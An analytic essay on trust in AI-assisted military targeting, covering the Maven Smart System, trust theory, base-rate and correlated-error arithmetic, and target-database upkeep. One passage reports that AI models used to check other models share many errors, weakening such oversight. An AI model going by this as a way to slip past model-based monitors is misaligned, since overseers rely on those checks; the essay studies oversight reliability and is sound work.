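# Trust in AI-enabled military decision support: data, models, operators, teams and command

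## What it means to trust an AI-supported decision process

An AI decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data and offers findings or options to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets on its own. Armed forces use decision support systems to look for targets, plan operations, track supplies and follow where friendly and hostile forces are. People do much of the work involved, though discussion of trust tends to start with whether the software is accurate and can explain its results. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argued that trust has to cover the whole process by which data becomes a basis for action, including the human work around the machine, and called this "process trust".

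### One finding, from sensor to decision

Suppose a drone films a truck parked beside a warehouse. Somebody chose to send the drone there, so a human decision has already shaped the data. Software then combines the video with the force's other data on the site, such as intercepted signals, satellite images and an old database entry about the building. A computer-vision model (a program trained on example pictures to recognise objects) marks the truck as a probable missile launcher. The mark appears on a map on an operator's screen, and she checks the footage before accepting or rejecting it. If she accepts it, staff officers include it in a briefing with other findings and a recommendation, and a commander decides whether to approve a strike.

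All these steps, whether a machine or a person performs them, make up the human-machine chain. When the commander hears the word "launcher", it is the result of six earlier steps, and he has probably seen only the briefing.

For the US military, much of this chain now runs through the Maven Smart System, a data-fusion and decision-support platform that Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to help intelligence analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Engineers thought that models could sift the footage and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the idea was right but not enough, because good models did little for analysts who had to switch between eight unconnected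 screens and pass their results on in PowerPoint slides. So the team studied how people worked and built one shared display, which Stanley calls a "single-pane-of-glass", where hundreds of users, from operators in the field to the President, can work at once.

The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. The five-year contract that Palantir won in 2024 was aimed at thousands of users in five combatant commands, the large headquarters that run US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A senior Pentagon official said that about 50,000 people used the system in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An expanded Marine Corps licence took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and every command in the service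 now has access (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The system is now also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). NATO's own version reached full operational capability in August 2026, and some 550 people have used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026, *Strategy and AI, Part I*).

Much of the American growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which a strike hit a school in the town of Minab. Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on a single target. These figures come from officials and are not all consistent. In May, Stanley reported over 50,000 users and a fourfold increase,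 without giving a starting date, but the count in Harper's report was already about 50,000 in January. Stanley also wrote that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds" and that AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone, but he gave no error rate for any step of the chain.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

It would be easy to read 100,000 users as 100,000 people who trust the system. The standard definitions rule that out.

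The best-known definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust is therefore needed only when there is something to lose. The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation, because people may also cooperate when a control mechanism compels them or when they have no alternative. A corporal who uses Maven because her unit has switched to it may be cooperating without trusting it. Alternatives are becoming scarcer. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Maven's user count could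 therefore be the same whether its users trust it a great deal or rather little.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies the concept of trust to machines, defining it as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you are vulnerable. This is compatible with defining trust as a willingness to depend on something, because a person who weighs the attitude against the risk at hand becomes willing or unwilling to depend. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, and it can occur without trust, just as trust can occur without reliance. An operator may trust a tool but leave it off because engaging it takes longer than doing the job by hand, while another may distrust it but use it because forty findings are waiting and the briefing starts in ten minutes.

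Trustworthiness is how far a system or process deserves trust, regardless of how people feel about it or whether they rely on it. For automation, Lee and See equate it with capability. Defence research can easily confuse trustworthiness with trust. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of human-machine teaming in the US military, found that few programmes examined trust directly. Most tried to "build trust into the system" through features such as explainability and robustness. Engineers can build in trustworthiness, but whether the operator then trusts the system depends on her experience, her temperament and the situation, and has to be established empirically.

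Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is at a given task. Too much trust, or overtrust, leads to misuse, while too little, or distrust, leads people to abandon a tool that would have helped them. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how closely trust is tied to particular functions of a system, which matters for a platform with many functions. Suppose a model correctly identifies tanks in open desert 95 times in 100 and trucks in a city 65 times in 100. An operator who expects it to be right about 80 times in 100 everywhere is correct on average, but she will doubt its tank identifications too much and accept its truck identifications too readily. Asking whether soldiers trust "Maven" invites this mistake, because the answer combines functions that may differ widely in quality.

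Lee and See name three bases on which trust should rest. Each corresponds to one of the three qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman thought made a person trustworthy.

| Basis of trust in automation | What a user needs to know | Counterpart in a person |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does, and how reliably it has done it so far | Ability |
| Process | How it works, and whether its algorithms suit this situation | Integrity |
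| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use is one they intended | Benevolence |

Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile. If an operator knows only that the truck detector has been right all month, one bad error leaves her with no other reason to trust it. If she also knows that the detector was trained on summer images and that the error occurred in snow, she can trust it less in snow and as much as before in other conditions.

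Bonnie Muir, an engineering psychologist whose 1994 paper on trust in automation underlies much of this work, wanted operators to be able to estimate how predictable a machine is. Her model borrowed three stages from research on close relationships, in which trust starts with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* recounts that she and Neville Moray tested the model in 1996 with operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, and that the results suggested the opposite order, with faith coming first. Any sign of incompetence also lowered the operators' trust, even when it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. One study of a simulated plant is weak evidence about headquarters staff, but if the pattern holds there, the tens of thousands of people who began using Maven in 2026 initially based their trust in it more on faith than on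 experience.

### The five trust points

In their scheme for military command as a whole, Balis and O'Neill name five "trust points" where an organisation has to decide how much trust is appropriate.

- Deployment trust concerns the decision to use AI for this purpose at all. Society, the armed force and the individual user each have to accept it.
- Data trust concerns the inputs. Some come from defence's own controlled holdings, others from open sources that nobody in defence controls, and an adversary may plant false data among them.
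- Process trust concerns how the system aggregates, analyses and interprets the data.
- Output trust concerns whether a decision-maker can act on what comes out. Staff can check a report on the position of their own units fairly easily, but an inference about what the enemy intends is much harder to verify.
- Organisational trust (they also write of the "ecosystem") concerns whether the structure of headquarters, the role of the commander and the division of authority suit decisions made with AI. Without changes here, they argue, a force merely digitises its old habits.

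Balis and O'Neill multiply trust across the points, so zero trust at one means zero overall. Lee and See's purpose corresponds to deployment in this scheme, their performance corresponds roughly to output, and process appears in both. Balis and O'Neill also treat data and organisation as separate points, which makes sense for a platform that draws on dozens of sources and serves a whole hierarchy. Lee and See discuss organisations mainly as an influence on a person's trust in a machine, whereas Balis and O'Neill make the organisation one of the things that people have to trust.

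### Process trust beyond the algorithm

In its narrow sense, process trust means trust in software. When Balis and O'Neill did their research in 2021 and 2022, confidence in British decision support tools was high for two reasons. The algorithms were fairly simple and predictable, and the small group of people who used the tools had helped develop them or knew someone who had, so their trust in a colleague extended to the colleague's software. Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust. Neither reason holds as tools become more complex and gain more users. Few of Maven's 100,000 users can know an engineer who works on it, and nobody wrote out a modern image model's behaviour rule by rule.

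Balis and O'Neill doubt that armed forces can keep demanding that AI systems explain themselves. A strict demand for explanations rules out the more powerful learning methods, and even a compelling explanation may be false. They write that process trust must also cover the human processes that feed the technology, work alongside it and receive its outputs, including how a force trains and develops its people and forms its teams.

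Balis and O'Neill make the point only briefly, but the example of the truck beside the warehouse supports it. Someone entered the record that describes the building, and Balis and O'Neill note that defence organisations often classify data inconsistently or inaccurately. The operator's check is worth little unless her training has taught her what this model tends to confuse with a launcher. Whether anyone listens to her doubts depends on how the team works, for instance on whether somebody has the job of objecting and enough standing to do it. The commander receives the result, and commanders have been known to send back intelligence that contradicts them and ask for more, which Balis and O'Neill call "decision-based evidence making".

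Suppose two headquarters use the same model, and all of this goes well in one and badly in the other. The model's error rate would be the same in both, but the rate of mistaken strikes would differ, and a test of the model alone would miss that difference. In Stanley's story of the eight screens, the Maven engineers also found that a good model achieved little inside a bad workflow.

Balis and O'Neill give an example that involves no AI, taken from an interview with a retired French colonel. When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in their equipment. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed. Confidence returned, although nobody had explained the packing mechanism to the paratroopers or shown them failure statistics. The rule gave the supervisor a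 strong reason to keep the machine in order, so it may have raised trustworthiness as well as trust. But such a rule can also restore confidence in a machine that is no better than before, and the anecdote does not show which happened.

If process trust takes in data entry, training, team habits and command culture, it begins to absorb data trust and organisational trust, and "we do not trust the process" becomes a complaint that nobody can act on. Lee and See's concept of specificity suggests a way to keep process trust useful. The whole chain has to be trustworthy, but people can calibrate their trust only one part at a time, such as a detector, a database or a team's way of checking. Balis and O'Neill themselves warn against relying too heavily on process trust as AI grows more capable, and want forces to strengthen the other trust points to compensate.

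### The objection that machines have no motives

Some critics hold that it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI at all. In the ordinary sense, trust requires a trustee who could betray you, which a bridge cannot do even if it collapses under you. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to a party "perceived to act and react with volition". They also considered predictability insufficient for trust. For example, if a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, his predictability leads them to withhold it. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, rejected trust in AI outright in a 2018 essay, *No One Should Trust AI*. Balis and O'Neill summarise her as arguing that nobody needs to trust an AI, because people can engineer it for accountability and hold other people to account when it fails.

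Balis and O'Neill reply by adapting the word "trust" to mean holding certain expectations about an AI's performance without assuming it has any motive. Positive expectations about behaviour may be sufficient. Part of their case is that computer scientists and governments already use the word this way, but that is a weak answer to someone who thinks the usage misleads. A better answer is that whoever relies on an AI is vulnerable whether or not it has a motive. The commander who approves the strike on the truck has risked lives on an expectation that he cannot fully check, and "trust" is a reasonable name for his position.

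Treating trust as trust in the whole process also narrows the dispute. Balis and O'Neill observe that in mature applications the trustee will probably be both the system and the people who provide it. Many of the people in that chain have motives, such as a supplier who wants the contract renewed or an analyst who does not want to delay the briefing. Trusting them is trust in the full sense of the 1995 definition, which includes integrity and benevolence, while trust in the image model is only an expectation about performance. Bryson wants responsibility to stay with people, and a concept of trust that includes them serves that aim better than one limited to the software. They still disagree about accountability and oversight. Bryson thinks engineering can make AI accountable, whereas Balis and O'Neill expect systems that nobody can fully follow and doubt that more human oversight of the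 technology will by itself prevent misuse.

In *Trusting machine intelligence* (2023), Michael Mayer of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (not the Mayer of the 1995 definition) describes a distinction that Heather Roff and David Danks drew in 2018 when writing about autonomous weapons. If a system is a tool, reliable and predictable behaviour is enough for trust. If it is more like a moral agent with values and preferences, the threshold is much higher, because the person who trusts it has to understand those values. Roff and Danks were uneasy about sorting every system into one of these two categories. Mayer keeps the distinction because he thinks that, as systems become autonomous, people come to depend on something akin to judgement.

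On this view, decision support mostly counts as a tool, and that seems right for the model that labels the truck. Its label is either correct or not, and an operator can learn most of what she needs from its error rate. Software that ranks targets or proposes courses of action is different. A ranking reflects a view of what matters, such as how much a launcher is worth against the risk to the people who live next door, and a record of past accuracy cannot show whether that view is acceptable. The values may come from people, either those who set the weights or those whose past decisions are in the training data. Whatever their source, someone who acts on the ranking adopts them, and reliability alone does not justify that.

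### What the deciding human gets to see

A common answer to these worries is that a human makes the decision. Balis and O'Neill call the distinction between decision support and decision-making a "reassuring illusion". They ask whether a lethal decision involves more human agency when a person makes it using data that algorithms have mined, sifted and interpreted than when a machine carries it out by itself. Their question is partly rhetorical, since a person's ability to refuse counts for something, but how much it counts depends on what she is able to refuse.

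Suppose the model examines 10,000 vehicles and marks 40 as probable launchers. The operator reviews all 40 carefully and rejects the bad ones. Her review can catch false alarms that look wrong on the screen, but it can't catch a launcher among the other 9,960, because she never sees them and has no reason to ask for any one of them. It also can't correct for missing evidence against a mark. If another camera filmed families walking in and out of the warehouse the day before, but the merging step did not attach that clip to the location, she can judge genuine footage soundly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Balis and O'Neill quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes algorithms as having "power over humans' cognitive intake". A system can determine what people consider without revealing what it left out. Mayer adds that users may not know how much AI has shaped the picture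 they work from, since it often goes unnoticed inside sensors and communications equipment.

Staff officers have always filtered what reaches a commander, and Balis and O'Neill point out that commanders have trusted fallible humans for millennia. AI decision support is also meant to filter, because nobody can watch all the video, and an analyst in the sixteenth hour of a shift misses things too. The comparison is fair, but AI differs from a staff officer in two ways. A commander can ask a staff officer what he set aside and why, and can learn over the months what that officer tends to overlook, whereas a model may offer no usable answer. Different officers also overlook different things, while a single platform repeats the same omission in every headquarters that uses it. The older, separate systems may have been slow and awkward, but some of them could have produced different results.

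How much the human decision adds therefore depends on the operator's access to other evidence. Mayer notes that in some settings a second sensor can confirm a finding, while in others people depend entirely on the machine's output. Mayer adds that under time pressure people may not examine the result critically even when they could. An operator who sees only the 40 marks is choosing from the software's selection, while one who can open the discarded images and has time to do so can check that selection as well as the labels.

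## How errors combine from one step to the next

Balis and O'Neill claim that trust multiplies across the five trust points, so that zero at one makes the whole zero, but they give no formula. The idea resembles a standard reliability calculation. Suppose a finding passes through five steps, each right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance that all five steps are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly one finding in four then contains a mistake.

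However, trust levels are not probabilities. A probability of 0.95 means 95 cases in 100, but "high" trust in the data has no such meaning, so multiplying it by "moderate" trust in the command has no defined result. Questionnaire scores don't solve this, because the product depends on how the scale is numbered. The lowest answer makes the product zero on a scale from 0 to 4, but not on a scale from 1 to 5.

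The claim about zero makes more sense as a claim about reliance. If a commander refuses to act on anything an AI system produces, the quality of the earlier steps doesn't affect his decision. But the corporal who uses Maven only because her unit does can act on its output without trusting the unit's choice to use it. Distrust of one part also doesn't always spread to the rest. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that experienced fighter pilots who worked with an unreliable drone kept most of their trust in the reliable ones, although earlier research had suggested that one unreliable component could lower operators' trust in a whole system.

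Multiplication fits trustworthiness better than trust, but the 77% figure still assumes that the steps fail independently. If all five steps fail on the same 5% of cases, such as those with snow on the ground, 95% of findings are right. That falls to 75% if no two steps ever fail on the same case. So where every step has to be right, shared errors make wrong findings somewhat less common.

A check is less useful when the reviewer and the machine make the same errors, because a reviewer helps only when the machine is wrong and she is right. If each is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases, but if they err in the same cases, both are wrong in 5% and the check catches no errors. Balis and O'Neill point out that headquarters already use redundancy and assurance processes to compensate for human weaknesses. How well these processes work depends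 on how many errors the checkers share.

### Ten thousand sites

In an invented example, a force is looking for military sites in a region with 10,000 sites, of which 100 are military. Its detector finds 90% of the military sites and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, giving 90 correct findings and 495 false ones. The positive predictive value, the share of positive findings that are correct, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

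Most of the sites the detector flags are civilian, even though it correctly classifies 95% of civilian sites, because the base rate (the share of all sites that are military) is low. There are 99 civilian sites for every military one, so a small error rate among the civilian sites produces more findings than a high success rate among the military sites. If half of the 10,000 sites were military, the same detector would give 4,500 correct findings and 250 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 95%. If only ten were military, it would be under 2%. A test on equal numbers of military and civilian pictures is therefore a poor guide to how many findings will be correct over a real city.

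Odds make the arithmetic easier to follow. Before the detector runs, the odds that a given site is military are 1 to 99. The detector flags military sites 18 times as often as civilian ones (90% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 99, the same 15% probability. An independent check multiplies the odds again by its own ratio.

Suppose a reviewer now examines all 585 findings, keeps 95% of the correct ones and removes 80% of the false ones. On average, 85.5 correct and 99 false findings remain, and the positive predictive value rises to about 46%. Her check multiplies the odds that a finding is correct by 4.75 (the 95% of correct findings she keeps divided by the 20% of false ones she keeps). This is a large improvement, but more than half of the findings that reach the briefing are still wrong, and she has removed four or five real sites.

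Suppose instead that she consults the database that the detector's software has already used, and that three quarters of the false findings come from bad records in it, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic. When she looks up the clinic, the database still lists it as a barracks, so she keeps the finding. She still removes 80% of the remaining quarter, but that is only 20% of all the false findings, so 396 remain. The positive predictive value is about 18%. She is as skilled and careful as before, but her check now multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

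The table shows that more reviewers would not solve the problem. The table is based on the assumptions that each extra reviewer works like the first and that nobody ever catches an error from the bad records.

| Who checks the findings | Correct findings left | False findings left | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| One independent reviewer | 85.5 | 99 | 46% |
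| Three independent reviewers | 77 | 4 | 95% |
| One reviewer with the faulty database | 85.5 | 396 | 18% |
| Three reviewers with the faulty database | 77 | 372 | 17% |

Three reviewers who use the same bad database do slightly worse than one, because each discards a few real sites and none catches the bad records. A human check adds safety in proportion to how independent it is of the machine. In this example the proportion is exact, because each reviewer removes 80% of the machine's errors that she does not share and none of those that she does.

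### Checks that share a source

This has happened without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) that an intelligence officer had the headquarters' street address but needed coordinates, and worked them out with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position.

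The CIA then reviewed the target in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. Reviewers at higher headquarters assumed the location was accurate and compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target, which Tenet called a "circular process". A separate search for embassies and other protected buildings nearby missed the embassy because every database still placed it at its old address, four miles away. Some US officials knew it had moved in 1996, but nobody consulted them.

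One officer did have independent information. He learned of the target by chance and remembered having read years earlier that the agency stood a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and found supporting evidence that evening, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he contacted Naples again, the aircraft was already on its way.

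Nuclear safety engineers have a formula for this kind of dependence. It comes from a 1983 handbook method called THERP, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, put it in a general form. If *k* is the chance that a second person fails when working independently, and *a* is the degree of dependence between 0 and 1, then the chance that the second person fails after the first has failed is

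*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

Working independently, the reviewer lets through 20% of false findings, so *k* is 0.20. With the faulty database, *a* is 0.75 and she lets through 80%. The handbook sets *a* at 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Engineers have used these values for four decades, although they had no documented basis. Yang and Park's estimates of *a* from student operators on a simulated reactor ranged from 20% to 100% for different pairs of tasks, with each estimate based on 12 to 16 runs. The formula is a clear way to think about a check, but nobody can yet look up the right value of *a* for a targeting cell.

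Shared error can also be expressed as a correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for two checkers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ whose errors have correlation *r*:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the reviewer would wrongly accept 20% of all the civilian sites if she saw them all. If her errors were independent of the detector's, both would be wrong about 1% of civilian sites, which gives the 99 false findings. A correlation of about 0.34 between their errors raises this to 4%, or 396 false findings. The check can therefore be almost worthless even when their errors are far from identical.

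Correlations of that size are common among language models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 of them judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal states, that share rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models also tend to share more of their errors. A force that buys a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

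People seem to be better checkers than a second model in this respect. On a set of AI oversight tasks, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of two models. But people who saw a model's suggested answers were right on only 20.6% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people who worked alone. These studies used text rather than drone footage, so we can't assume their figures apply to targeting.

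*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), written for nuclear plants, traces dependence to a shared mindset, in which people settle on a wrong picture of the situation and keep acting on it. A different crew or a long interval may not make a check independent, because a whole organisation can have the same mindset. New information helps if it is enough to change people's understanding and they don't explain it away. Whaley and Kelly expect little independence from a second checker who stands at the operator's shoulder, knows and trusts the operator, and doesn't fill in a form.

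To check the 585 findings independently, the reviewer mainly needs data the detector didn't use, such as fresh imagery or a call to someone who has visited the building. Proposals to require a non-AI source rest on the same reasoning. A different method can also help. For example, if the detector judges a building by its shape, she might watch who goes in and out over a week. Getting new data and using a different method both take time, and she also needs time to form her own view before she sees the machine's label.

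### The threshold of an alarm

So far the detector's error rates have been fixed, but its designers can change them. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1940s, describes the effects of such changes. The classic example is the wartime radar operator, who had to decide whether a spot on the screen was an aircraft or noise (Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* is one introduction). The decision has four possible outcomes: a hit (reporting a real aircraft), a miss (not reporting a real aircraft), a false alarm (reporting noise as an aircraft) and a correct rejection (not reporting noise).

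Signal detection theory separates two properties of any detector, human or machine. Sensitivity is how well it can tell a real signal from noise. The threshold is how much evidence it needs before it reports a signal. A lower threshold gives more hits but more false alarms, and only greater sensitivity can increase hits and reduce false alarms at the same time.

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) set out the rule in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. If one site in 100 is military and a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, the detector should flag a site only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from a military site as from a civilian one. If a false alarm does twice as much harm as a miss, the evidence should be at least 198 times as likely. People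 adjust their own thresholds too little when base rates or harms change, and the evidence Meyer and Kuchar cite for this includes studies of military target detection.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to a person monitoring an alarm, as in a cockpit or a power plant. They treated the alarm and the person as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of hits and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, because the threshold also determines the person's workload and how she responds to the alarm. Setting the threshold with her workload in mind can greatly improve the pair's performance.

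The detector from the example shows why. Suppose its designers chose the setting with 90% hits and 5% false alarms because it did best when the detector was tested alone, and the reviewer has time to check only 300 findings properly. She takes them in no particular order and gets through about half of the 585, passing on an average of 44 real sites and 51 false ones. If the designers raise the threshold so that the detector finds only 80% of the military sites, its false alarm rate falls to about 1.9%, assuming the same sensitivity and the bell-shaped distributions usual in the theory. It then flags 264 sites. The reviewer can check them all, and on average she passes on 76 real sites and 37 false ones. The detector misses twice as many military sites as before, but together it and the reviewer find 32 more.

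With more reviewers, the best threshold would be less strict, because they could sort through the extra false alarms to recover sites that a strict detector misses. *On Optimizing Human-Machine Task Assignments* (2015) found this pattern in an image-detection experiment. When people had more time for checking, the best setting made the machine's own output less accurate.

Even a well-matched person and aid may gain less from working together than hoped. Meyer and Kuchar measured sensitivity on a scale where zero means guessing, and assumed that the aid and the person drew on independent information. If each scores 1, they can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid scores 2 and the person 1, they reach only 2.06, so the person adds very little.

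To get even these gains, the person has to give the aid the right weight. She should need less evidence when the alarm sounds and more when it is silent, and the difference should be larger for a better aid. In mathematical terms, her trust is calibrated when her evidence threshold moves as far as the aid's quality justifies. The pair can do worse than she would alone if she trusts a poor aid too much, and worse than the machine alone if she trusts a very good one too little.

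Correlated errors reduce the possible gain further. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a certain correlation, no rule for combining a person's and a machine's answers can beat the better of the two, even if it weighs their confidence. Their simple formula for that limit holds only for detectors that do little better than chance, so it can't be used to calculate the limit for a good detector. Their result also covers only answers already given, so it does not apply when a reviewer phones someone who knows the building and gets evidence that neither she nor the machine had.

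## The data the system gathers

The calculation for the 10,000 sites assumes that each picture shows the site it is numbered for. A real system has to establish that first, and it works with much more than pictures.

The drone's camera records what the truck beside the warehouse looks like at one moment. An intercepted radio signal shows that somebody transmitted and roughly where from, but not what is there. A commercial satellite company may sell a picture of the same street taken days earlier. Open sources, such as a resident's video on social media, can show the scene from much closer than any drone, but the places and dates given for them are often unreliable. Stored intelligence is what analysts wrote about the warehouse in earlier years. Logistics records mostly cover a force's own side, such as how much fuel a base has left, so an error in them is more likely to spoil a plan than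 to put a bomb in the wrong place. Stanley reported that during Operation Epic Fury his teams added new signals sources to Maven, met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours and set up two-way sharing of logistics and personnel data.

Balis and O'Neill think that data is harder to test than hardware or software. One reason is that engineers can run a program against questions with known answers, but to find out whether an entry about a warehouse is right, somebody has to check what is in the warehouse today.

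### Matching data to one place, object and time

Data fusion means combining data from several sources into one account. Before software can combine a video, an intercept and a database entry, it has to establish that all three concern the same place, object and time.

Matching data by location is hard in a city. Suppose a district has 2,000 buildings per square kilometre and the intercept locates the transmitter to within 50 metres. A circle of that radius contains about 16 buildings, while one with a radius of 10 metres contains fewer than one on average. Software that attaches the less precise signal to the nearest known military site has little basis for choosing that site over the other buildings in the circle. Timing causes a similar problem. Video from Monday and an intercept from Wednesday may not describe the same truck, because the first truck could have left in between.

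Software can wrongly combine data about two different things, or fail to combine data about the same thing. The second mistake can hide a correction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a set of US rules since replaced by newer ones, acknowledged that the main target database sometimes held more than one number for a single site. If a report that a barracks has become a clinic is filed under one number, a planner who looks up the other number won't see it.

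A wrong join is worse because it tends to lead to more wrong joins. Suppose the intercept came from the building behind the warehouse. Once the warehouse record contains one military signal, the next signal from the same transmitter seems to fit it better, so the software may attach that one too. After a week, the record could hold six intercepts and a suspicious truck, with no entry that contradicts the others.

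A confidence score calculated from merged data doesn't reflect the chance that the data were wrongly matched, unless the designers include it. If a conclusion is 95% likely to be right when the data belong together and 10% likely when they don't, and the match has a 70% chance of being right, the score should be about 70% (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10). An operator who sees 95% instead can't tell that the match is the main source of uncertainty.

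### How a target record is made and kept

US forces keep standing records of facilities they might attack. Under the 2016 standards, an analyst who had found a possible target first searched for an existing record, so that the site wouldn't get a second number. If she found none, she nominated a new record. Only the "responsible producer", the organisation with authority over that subject, could create, change or delete records in the controlled part of the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the national store of finished intelligence. Targeting staff then added their own analysis and kept it with the record in an electronic folder.

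| Part of the record | What it held |
|---|---|
| Basic Encyclopedia number and suffix | A unique identifier; the first two characters of the suffix showed which centre had created the record |
| Category code | The site's main function |
| Coordinates | The site's approximate centre, for reference only; certified analysts measured aimpoints separately |
| Remarks | Dated text on the site's layout, function and value to the enemy, and on civilian objects nearby |
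| Confidence level | An analyst's rating, which stayed at "Truth Cannot Be Judged" unless she chose another |
| Sources | The serial number, originator and date of each report used |

The CIA and the defence, imagery and signals intelligence agencies then vetted the target by voting on whether the folder described the site correctly. They normally had ten working days for about 20 targets, or 48 hours in urgent cases. The standards exempted obviously military units and equipment from vetting. They also allowed a commander to skip it altogether, but advised against doing so. A separate review then checked the target against the law and the commander's aims before it went on a list.

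A sample folder in the standards, for an imaginary country, shows what vetting can catch. The imagery agency agrees with the description but asks staff to change a label on a graphic that is nearly four years old from "Unidentified Area" to "Recreation Area", and to list that area among the places a strike could harm. The folder also contains an apparently unintended mistake. Of two remarks with the same date, one places the site 37 kilometres west-northwest of the main city and the other places it about 33 kilometres north-northeast.

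### Why an old record looks like a new one

A record that contains only an identifier, a category code and a pair of coordinates does not show how old it is. Software that draws a map from such records uses the same symbol for a site that somebody checked last week and one that nobody has looked at since 2014.

The dates in the record could mislead. Each remark began with a "date of last information", which the standards defined as the date somebody created or revised the remark. If an analyst described a barracks from a 2012 photograph and a colleague tidied the wording in 2019, the remark would carry the 2019 date. A planner could find out that the evidence was older by opening the list of sources, but she would do so only if she had a reason to check.

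The standards had three rules against ageing.

- Staff rechecked target graphics every five years during routine planning, and in a crisis as quickly as possible before operations began.
- Agencies vetted a target again only if somebody had observed a significant change in what the site did.
- Each command set a limit on the age of the intelligence behind the targets on its lists. A target that passed the limit came off the list until it had gone through vetting and validation again.

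The second rule saves work, but it depends on somebody watching the site. The third is stronger, though it covered only targets already on a list, and each command chose its own limit. In *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, Lowell cites a former senior defence official who said that a building in the database may not be reviewed again until planners consider striking it. Pentagon investigators have found that the strike at Minab was based on outdated intelligence.

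Checking records more often greatly reduces the number that are wrong. Suppose one site in fifty changes its use each year. If staff recheck every record once every five years and spread the work evenly, about 49 records in every 1,000 are wrong at any moment. With yearly checks, about 10 are. There is no published figure for how often real sites change use, but the rate is presumably much higher in a war, when people move into whatever buildings are still standing.

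### Corrections, labels and gaps

A record can stay wrong after somebody notices the error. Under the 2016 standards, a planner who found an error sent a change request to the responsible producer, and the old entry stood until the producer acted. Staff could not alter a target's intelligence while agencies were voting on it, so a correction might have to wait for the vote. MIDB copied its changes continuously to its other sites, but not to lists that people had already pasted into briefings. Intelligence too secret for MIDB stayed in other systems. In the extreme case, the 1999 embassy bombing, some officials knew the right address, but none of the databases had it.

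Balis and O'Neill describe both secrecy markings and the classification of sites by function as inconsistent. Under the US standards, a building with several functions could have one record under its main function or a separate record for each. Suppose a communications centre has a clinic on the ground floor. Software that searches for medical category codes will find the clinic if it has its own record, but will miss it if it appears only in the written description of the centre.

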